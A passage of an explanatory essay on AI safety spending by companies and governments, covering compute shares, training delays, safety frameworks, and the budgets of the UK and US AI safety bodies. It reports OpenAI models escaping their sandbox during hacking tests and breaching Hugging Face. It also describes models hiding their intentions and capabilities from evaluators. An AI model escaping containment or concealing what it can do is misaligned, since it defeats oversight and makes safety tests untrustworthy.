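The swine flu program is easier to judge because it reached only about a fifth of Americans. The virus could still have infected most Americans and people abroad, so the vaccine can't explain why the pandemic never came. If the campaign had reached everyone by the fall, as Ford intended, its leaders could have claimed that it stopped a pandemic in the United States, and only the lack of cases abroad would have been evidence against that claim.

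An organization can get some evidence without waiting for a disaster. It can test the protective measure on something harmless, as NASA did with the asteroid Dimorphos, or count the dangers it has found and ruled out. These results show whether the measure works, but not whether anyone would have needed it. Organizations can also study the results afterward, but Quiggin found that neither the Australian nor the American government seriously evaluated its year-2000 spending. Australia's official account was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs with benefits. A planned comparison, such as leaving half of an agency's less important computers unrepaired, would have been more informative, but any manager who proposed that in 1999 would have taken the blame for any failures.

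## What does this predict for AI companies' safety spending?

AI safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that go into preventing severe harm from AI systems, rather than into ordinary product quality. If this work succeeds, nobody will see the disaster it prevented. Managers who fixed the Year 2000 computer bug had the same problem, but they had a fixed deadline and could set a computer's clock forward to see what would break. AI companies are worse placed because they have no such deadline or test.

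The behavior of insurers, boards and governments toward other unprecedented risks suggests four predictions about this spending.

| Prediction | Mechanism | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending follows incidents more than forecasts | People give little weight to dangers they haven't experienced, and after an incident it is harder to defend doing nothing | A large, lasting increase that no incident prompted |
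| Money goes first to harms that bring lawsuits or lost customers | The company bears these costs itself | Budgets that favor remote catastrophes over everyday failures |
| Spending falls short where losses exceed the company's worth or rivals benefit from the research | The company pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit | Spending close to what a calculation for society would support |
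| Costly restraint depends on rivals or stays small | A company that slows down alone may lose its lead | A company giving up months of its lead, whatever its rivals do |

None of these predictions is a true forecast, because most of the events happened first. But the first three follow from older work. Economists described judgment-proof companies in the 1980s, studies of flood insurance showed people reacting to the latest flood, and in 2025 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discussed AI companies' weak incentives to fund shared safety research. The prediction about restraint was fitted to events after they happened. The idea that competition discourages caution is old, but this version describes what Anthropic did in February 2026, and the words "or stays small" allow for what it did in November.

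### What the companies spend

The leading AI companies publish few figures on safety spending. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. If all of that went to research, 6% would be $2.4 billion a year. The real figure for safety research must be lower, because some of the computing power serves customers. Total safety spending would also include salaries and the cost of screening customers' requests for misuse. Even $2.4 billion is about a fortieth of the $100 billion a year that the economist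 Charles Jones considers easy to justify for the whole United States.

Staffing figures are also incomplete. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in November the company planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. That increase equals about 2% of the workforce, but it doesn't show the size of the whole safety staff.

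OpenAI reports that a monitoring system it introduced in August 2026 increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The system covers only the riskiest work. If that work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add about 2% to the total.

Even a single company could report several different percentages for safety, depending on what it counts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. In its invented example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to making models more capable, 4% to other research, such as safety, and 4% to filters that guard against misuse. The company could report that safety research takes 4% of its total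 computing power, that it takes about 6% of its research computing power, or that safety research and filters together take 8% of the total.

It is also hard to say which work counts as safety. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, but also to be honest and harmless. Any split of its cost between safety and capability is partly a matter of choice. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability work, because companies might otherwise relabel their research to get around a limit. A company that wants to look careful has an incentive to count those cases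 as safety work.

OpenAI's best-known safety promise shows how much the wording matters. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised share.

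Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount would soon have been a small share of its computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing roughly triples each year. At that rate, a fifth of the computing OpenAI had in 2023 would be less than 1% of what it had three years later.

### Does the money follow incidents?

OpenAI's record mostly fits this prediction. The 2023 pledge was based on a forecast that superintelligence might arrive within the decade. No accident had prompted the pledge, and nothing outside the company required OpenAI to keep it.

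The events of 2026 went differently. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when they escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. On August 7, after an unreleased model called Astra did very well in internal tests, OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. Constantin reports that by August 18 OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI had also begun the new monitoring and said it would cover the cost.

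OpenAI gave both the breach and the test result as reasons, so nobody outside the company can say how much it would have done after only one of them. The test result was a kind of forecast, since Astra had no part in the breach and hadn't harmed anyone. But OpenAI seems to have treated the breach as a disaster that almost happened, and seeing a near miss that way leads people to take precautions.

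Anthropic provides the main evidence against the prediction. In August it said it didn't need to slow down. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents." If so, Anthropic delayed training as a precaution, without an incident of its own to prompt it. OpenAI's breach and a researcher's public resignation in September may still have influenced the decision, and we can't separate their effects from the timing alone.

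Forecasts of AI risk had been available for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reported in October. A chief executive who already believes this is unlikely to spend much more on safety because experts in a new survey estimate 10%. If Anthropic spends too little on safety, the cause is more likely to be an incentive than a mistake about the odds.

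### Do lawsuits and customers come first?

A company already has good reasons to prevent harms that its customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that when a product injures the people who buy it, the market adds to the pressure from the courts. For example, customers can leave after a chatbot gives them bad advice. People who have never used the chatbot can't pressure the company by taking their business elsewhere, even if they would die in a pandemic that it helped to cause.

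Child safety fits the prediction about lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and in September the company launched parental controls for ChatGPT. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. But the death was also an incident, so the parental controls support the prediction about incidents just as well.

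A proper test of the prediction would need budgets divided by type of harm. Anthropic's 6% doesn't separate spending on everyday failures from spending on catastrophes. The purposes of its November delay count somewhat against the prediction, because no customer sues over a model that might be misaligned in the future. But theft of a model would hurt the company directly, so the delay partly protected its own property.

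### Where would spending fall short?

The judgment-proof problem is smaller for the largest AI companies than for most firms. Anthropic's market value was around $1 trillion in late November 2026. Its shareholders would bear the full cost of a $100 billion disaster, at least on paper, but almost none of the cost of extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion, more than 3,000 times the company's value.

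The calculation leaves out the fact that the company's executives would die too, which gives them an important personal reason to spend more than shareholders' losses would justify. This incentive doesn't make them count everyone else's lives, and it has no effect on an executive who thinks the danger is remote.

AI companies have a separate reason to underspend on safety research that also benefits their competitors. Suppose a new safety technique costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five companies $50 million in expected losses. The technique would be worth $250 million to the industry, but a company that paid for it alone and published the results would lose $50 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that the industry shares a reputation. An accident like Three Mile Island at one AI company would damage the others, and each company has little reason to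 consider that damage when deciding how careful to be.

Amodei's proposals are consistent with such a shortfall. He wants to keep the existing rules that make companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but he disagrees with people who think "liability is enough alone to ensure safety" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An executive who thought companies already had the right incentives would not need to ask for regulation as well. His support for regulation is weaker evidence than a budget would be, since a leading company may also favor rules that burden its competitors.

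The public figures aren't enough to determine how large the shortfall is. Someone would also have to estimate how much risk another $1 billion of safety work removes, and nobody has reliable data on that. Some companies also publish safety research that their rivals can use, although by the simple calculation they shouldn't pay for it.

### Does restraint depend on rivals?

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. It dropped this promise in February 2026. It now publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" instead, goals that it grades itself on, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

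Investors got a similar message from Anthropic's prospectus in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who read it closely, concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. In his view, the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has reasons to sound ordinary, so the prospectus may understate what its leaders would give up.

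Slowing down only if others do too can be sensible even for someone who cares only about safety. One reader of StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads, but 60% if Anthropic stops, nobody follows, and somebody else leads instead. Now suppose the chance would be 95% if everyone slowed down together. Stopping first is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 57% chance of persuading the others.

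The weakness in this reasoning is the 80% and 60% figures, because every company can believe it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. If three companies reason this way, all three keep racing, and each can defend its decision with the same arithmetic.

Competition also doesn't explain every decision to spend little on safety. A company can take computing power for safety from its customers instead of from its research on stronger models. In Gan's economic model, this doesn't delay new capabilities, so the company would lose revenue but wouldn't have to fall behind in the race for better models. With Gan's baseline limit on how much service customers can lose, the shift cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. These results depend on assumptions about what safety research achieves.

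Anthropic's training delay is the hardest case to classify. The company moved the start from November to January without waiting for a rival to do the same. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Eli Lifland works. Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the delay.

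Both descriptions could be right. A six-week delay may be costly to a company that wants to release its next product before a competitor, and still do little to slow the technology. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and was moving its computers to the next stage of work. If so, the delay may have cost it very little.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The table compares these steps with the cap on capability research that Larsen and Dean propose. The table's estimates all come from the AI Futures Project,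 which favors a much slower pace, and they measure delays to slightly different milestones.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | Anthropic did this alone | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | Anthropic will try this alone | About 2 weeks, if it continues throughout the period of fastest progress |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Amodei wants a law | About 2 months |
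| Capability research limited to 15% of computing power | Larsen and Dean's proposal for the industry | About a year |

No company has acted alone on the steps with the largest estimated effects. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, likewise called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would let developers pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Deutscher reports that they also said OpenAI had taken a step with its next flagship model similar to Anthropic's delay.

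Some recent decisions don't fit this prediction. OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in August, while Anthropic was saying that it saw no need to slow down. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Neither company made these steps conditional on what its rivals did. The prediction holds only if the steps turn out to be small, and it isn't very useful if any counterexample can be dismissed as small. A fairer test is whether any company accepts a delay of more than three months in its most capable models while its rivals continue, since most leading companies would lose their lead in that time.

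### Test results in place of a loss record

An insurer wants past claims before it sets a price, and the Tokyo High Court wanted a reliable forecast before it would hold TEPCO's directors liable. AI companies have neither for the dangers that worry them most, so some of them use test results in place of a record of losses. In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, such as hacking well-defended systems, describes tests for it, and sets a threshold. The company also specifies the safeguards it must have before it trains or releases a model that crosses the threshold.

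OpenAI had defined the "critical" level of hacking skill in advance, so nobody had to argue from scratch about whether Astra's abilities were alarming. The company acted because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, which meant the people who wanted to continue had to show that it hadn't. The 1% threshold for asteroid warnings is also set in advance and has the same advantage.

The method works best for hacking, because testers can give a model a computer system and see whether it breaks in. Testers learn much less from a harmless trial about whether a model would resist human control if it had the chance. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its models increasingly get around some safety techniques, for example by hiding what they are trying to do, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result." Anthropic also depends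 on its models for a growing share of its safety research.

Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If models learn to hide what they can do and the test catches only half of the dangerous ones, that chance rises to about 5%. The test report would look the same in both cases, and nobody knows the true catch rate.

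Even an accurate test measures only what a model can do. It doesn't measure the probability that somebody will misuse the model or the size of the loss, so a company can't calculate an expected loss from it. The company can use the result to trigger a safeguard it has already chosen, but not to determine whether that safeguard is worth $10 million or $10 billion.

Choosing a measure for shared limits is also difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "perplexity," which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. He pointed out that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, where models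 learn many of their useful skills. A company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model by spending more on that stage.

Companies also write their own frameworks and can change them, as Anthropic did in February. Outside evaluators can help, but readers may have to trust conclusions they can't check. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This may be a good reason, since the evidence could speed up a rival's research, but it means competition limits outside scrutiny as well as safety spending.

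Lifland doubts that thresholds are the right basis for slowing down. He argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgments about which models are too dangerous, and he prefers caps on the computing power that goes into AI research. An auditor can count chips without deciding how dangerous a model is, but a regulator would still need a reason to set the cap at 15% rather than 50%.

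### Reasons to expect more spending

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, according to Nolan, and Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. The founders kept control when Anthropic sold shares to the public. According to its prospectus, a company they own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally chooses a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity.

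Anthropic's directors therefore have much more freedom than an ordinary board to pay for safety that shareholders wouldn't fund. But the founders weren't due to receive their 50.1% of the votes until just before the November offering, so this arrangement doesn't help explain why the company dropped its pause commitment in February.

Anthropic has sometimes accepted large costs. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals to do the same. The refusal cost the company business, but it didn't threaten its technical lead, because it restricted customers rather than slowing research.

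Safety can also help a company compete. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top," in which one company's good practices attract staff and its rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. He has an interest in this account, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes standards down. The effect should be stronger for practices that job candidates can see, such as admitting outside evaluators, than for the share of computing power that goes to safety.

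Current and former staff of these companies have also pressed for more caution. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter about slowing down that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed over the summer. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, and didn't ask any company to slow down alone.

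## What does this predict for government spending on AI safety?

Past spending on other unprecedented risks suggests that governments will start small on AI safety. They will first fund organizations that test and monitor AI, because a few million dollars for information is easier to defend than billions for protection. Larger sums will come through national security, where officials already have programs to defend against attackers and planners are used to working from imagined scenarios.

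Budgets should also jump after an incident and then decline, as flood insurance purchases do after a flood. In countries that fund programs one year at a time, the new bodies will be exposed to every budget dispute and change of government. As with the predictions about companies, most of the evidence existed before the predictions were made. The decline is the exception, because too little time has passed to observe one.

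### Small bodies that test and monitor

Britain set up the first government AI safety body in 2023 with £100 million, before AI had caused any disaster. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says it tests leading systems before their release, informs policymakers about new risks, and has more than £15 million for research grants. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

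| Body | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Testing, advice and research |
| US center for AI standards | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Voluntary testing of American and foreign models |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million to start in 2024 | Enforcing EU rules for general-purpose models, and promoting AI |
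| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Research on AI risks |

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on promoting AI. It is the only one of the four that can punish a company. Starting in August 2026, the EU's AI Act lets it fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The others depend largely on companies' cooperation.

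Before the events of 2026, DSIT (2025) planned to cut the British institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year for the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations." If prices rise by 2.5% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 18% less than £66 million did in 2025/26. Over the same period, the models that the institute tests were certain to become more numerous and more capable.

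### The American center

The US center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The center has kept its money through these changes, but it has lost much of its leadership and independence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, describes how a director was hired and fired within days in April. The replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has run the center since. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear officials could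 now soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

The center has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August Congress began asking why. Ending publication may do more lasting damage than the change in reporting lines, because a testing body cannot point to disasters it has prevented, and its published findings are the best evidence that it deserves its budget. The White House had itself asked Congress for $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of advanced models, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

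The wording of the center's appropriation does little to protect its funding. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the fiscal 2026 text, which provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the center. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the center without violating the instruction.

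For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to raise the center's budget from about $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it includes about $1 million of routine adjustments. The request would also pay for 34 new AI positions at NIST. It would cut NIST's total budget by 54%, but that figure exaggerates the change because the 2026 total included $663 million for projects that members of Congress had picked. Without those projects, the cut is 28%.

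A bill to put the center into law would authorize less than the White House requested. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee passed the bill unanimously on June 25 and that it would allow $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required." If the bill becomes law, Congress must still appropriate the money before the center can receive it.

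Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. House appropriators proposed $725 million for NIST's laboratory programs, close to the request, but that total doesn't determine the center's share. The Senate's draft came out on November 12, and *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) describes wide gaps between the two chambers on science spending. A temporary law keeps agencies running until December 11 but generally blocks new programs. The center could be a quarter of the way through the fiscal year before it learns whether it can hire anyone.

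The British institute has faced less disruption. It survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a later change of prime minister, and its budget plan covers four years. British spending to promote AI was less secure. The new government canceled £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing projects in 2024, then later revived part of the plan. Two countries are too few to show that annual budgets caused the difference, especially since the American center's worst troubles came from the White House rather than from congressional appropriators.

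### Does the larger money come through national security?

The British figures fit this prediction well. On October 24, 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The itemized sums total £621 million, of which £415 million goes to security programs, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

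| Security program | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Center for finding software vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

Over 70% of the security money is for defending against hackers and diseases. These defenses would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless, and their supporters can point to real cyberattacks and to Covid-19. OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to give the laboratory resources worth up to £200 million, twice what the government is paying. This help is welcome, but it gives two of the companies whose models might help make a weapon a large role in defending against it.

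In the United States, the pattern so far shows more clearly in who is in charge than in budgets. On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Gates and Szakal list cyber, chemical and biological threats and Chinese models among the center's subjects.

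The largest proposed increase is for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. It received $235 million for 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*) and would get $414.2 million under the committee's 2027 draft (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The increase is about 18 times the center's budget. Counting this money as AI safety spending would make the prediction look better than it is, because the bureau controls exports of many technologies besides AI, and keeping chips from a foreign rival does little to make American models safer. Intelligence agencies may also have AI risk spending that no public budget shows.

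### How small are these sums?

Governments spend far more on promoting AI than on AI safety. In July 2026, US agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is 500 times the center's annual budget, or 100 times if the agencies spread the money over five years. The pledge came as overall federal research funding was set to decline (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

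The British gap is narrower. Britain's main research funder plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is nearly seven times what DSIT had planned for the institute over those years, or about four and a half times with the new £120 million included. Canada's safety institute received about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package in 2024.

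These ratios show what governments find easy to fund, but not the right balance. Spending on AI promotion covers expensive computers and laboratories, while testing a model mostly takes skilled people and access to it. Some of the research money will also support safety work that isn't labeled as such.

The public budgets look even smaller against Charles Jones's benchmark of 1% of GDP. That is about $310 billion a year for the United States, or 31,000 times the center's budget, and roughly £30 billion for Britain, or 500 times the institute's. But the benchmark covers the whole country's spending, including by companies, and it rests on disputed assumptions. A testing body also could not usefully spend $310 billion. The comparison shows that the public budgets are tiny, but it does not show how much larger they should be.

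Break-even analysis is more informative at this scale. The center's $10 million a year is worth spending if it lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Raising the budget to $100 million, as Obernolte proposed, requires a further reduction of 0.09 points. If the disaster has a 1% chance each year, the extra money has to eliminate about an eleventh of that risk. That is a lot to expect of a body that can test models but can't stop their release, so Obernolte's uncertainty about the right figure was reasonable. Keeping the budget at $10 million is harder to justify, since NASA's asteroid defense, which also started small, gets about 34 times as much.

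### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with the support of 30 countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma." Because AI can advance quickly, governments often have to decide before they have much evidence about a risk. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make protection impossible.

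Suppose, as a simplified example, that there is a 10% chance an AI danger is real, and that a $1 billion program would prevent $20 billion of harm if it is. Starting the program now would prevent an average of $2 billion of harm, for an average net gain of $1 billion. A government that waits for proof saves its money if the danger isn't real, but it gets protection only if the proof arrives in time.

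| Chance that proof arrives in time, if the danger is real | Average gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $380 million | Act now |
| 40% | $760 million | Act now |
| 60% | $1.14 billion | Wait |
| 80% | $1.52 billion | Wait |

The two choices are equal at about 53%. People who agree about the size and probability of the danger can therefore still disagree about spending if they expect different amounts of warning.

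*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. It favors spending on resilience, the ability to withstand many kinds of shock, and on reducing uncertainty. Better defenses against hackers, for example, are useful regardless of who attacks or with what tools. This approach wastes little money if forecasts of catastrophe are wrong. Most of Britain's October package fits this approach, though ministers may not have had the argument in mind.

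Resilience helps less against an accident that does most of its harm before anyone can respond, or against a danger that existing defenses weren't built for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also objects that regulators who need strong evidence of harm before they act will systematically neglect some risks, because the evidence on those risks is hard to gather and the companies hold much of it. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking was harmful, which delayed regulation long after the evidence was strong.

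The tobacco comparison supports suspicion of companies that ask for delay, but researchers could already count smoking's victims. When a danger is unprecedented, honest people can also find the evidence weak. The argument that proof will come too late applies equally to every imagined catastrophe, so a government can't use it to choose which ones to spend money on.

The two sides are closer on what to do next. Casper and his co-authors want rules that make companies produce evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favor reporting and transparency. If a reporting system in the example costs $50 million and raises the chance of timely proof from 40% to 80%, waiting gains an average of $1.47 billion, more than acting at once or waiting without reports.

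### Laws that buy evidence

In September 2025, California adopted a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law took effect in January 2026. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

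These laws are easy for a legislature to fit into a budget because the companies pay most of the cost and the reporting rules stay in force without a new appropriation every year. The reports can also serve as a record of near misses, which an AI regulator could analyze much as the US nuclear regulator analyzes reactor incidents.

The analysts would need companies to disclose how much they use AI agents as well as how many incidents they have. If reports double in a year while companies run ten times as many agents, the number of reports per agent has fallen by 80%. Reports may also rise because companies have become better at noticing problems. And the analysts would have to judge how each incident might have ended, without the tested models of pumps and valves that nuclear engineers have.

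Federal proposals could add to this evidence or reduce it. The bill to put the US center into law relies on voluntary cooperation, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Another bill, which the committee approved in June, would create a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems. A broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), has a section on governing frontier AI, and Roll Call reports that it would also override many state AI laws. If a federal law replaced California's reporting rules with weaker ones, the government would lose a cheap source of warning and save almost nothing.

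### Did the incidents of 2026 move budgets?

The table gives the main public decisions before and after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| April | White House asks to raise the US center's budget to about $27 million | Budget request |
| June 25 | House committee approves $20 million a year for the center | Authorization bill |
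| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | |
| September | Trump asks AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" | Voluntary pact |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Task force |
| October 24 | Britain announces £120 million more for its institute | New money |
| November 12 | Senate draft raises funding for export controls | Draft appropriation |

Britain did release £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had put governments under pressure to act. A year earlier, DSIT had planned no increase through 2029/30. But AI models also improved greatly during that year, and a new chancellor was presenting a budget anyway. The incidents probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the money they account for.

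By early December, the incidents had led to speeches, a voluntary pact and a task force in the United States, but no additional money for the center. The White House has proposed only one large increase for the center. It did so three months before the breach, and officials justified the increase mainly by the need to beat foreign competitors. In April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) had also urged appropriators to fund NIST's AI work in full. Support for a larger budget therefore didn't depend on an incident.

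Congress has not finished a regular budget since July, so it is too early to conclude that the Hugging Face breach had no effect on American spending. Congress can act faster than its regular budget process, though. In 1976 it funded the swine flu vaccine within three months of the outbreak at Fort Dix. But that outbreak had already killed someone and came with a deadline, whereas nobody is known to have died in the breach, and it created no deadline.

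The British institute's budget will be a test of the prediction that funding falls when no further incident occurs. If the institute spends the £120 million evenly over the three years from 2027/28, its budget will rise from £60 million a year to £100 million. The prediction will look right if no further incident occurs and the next plan cuts the budget back toward £60 million, and wrong if ministers make the higher figure permanent after several years without an incident.
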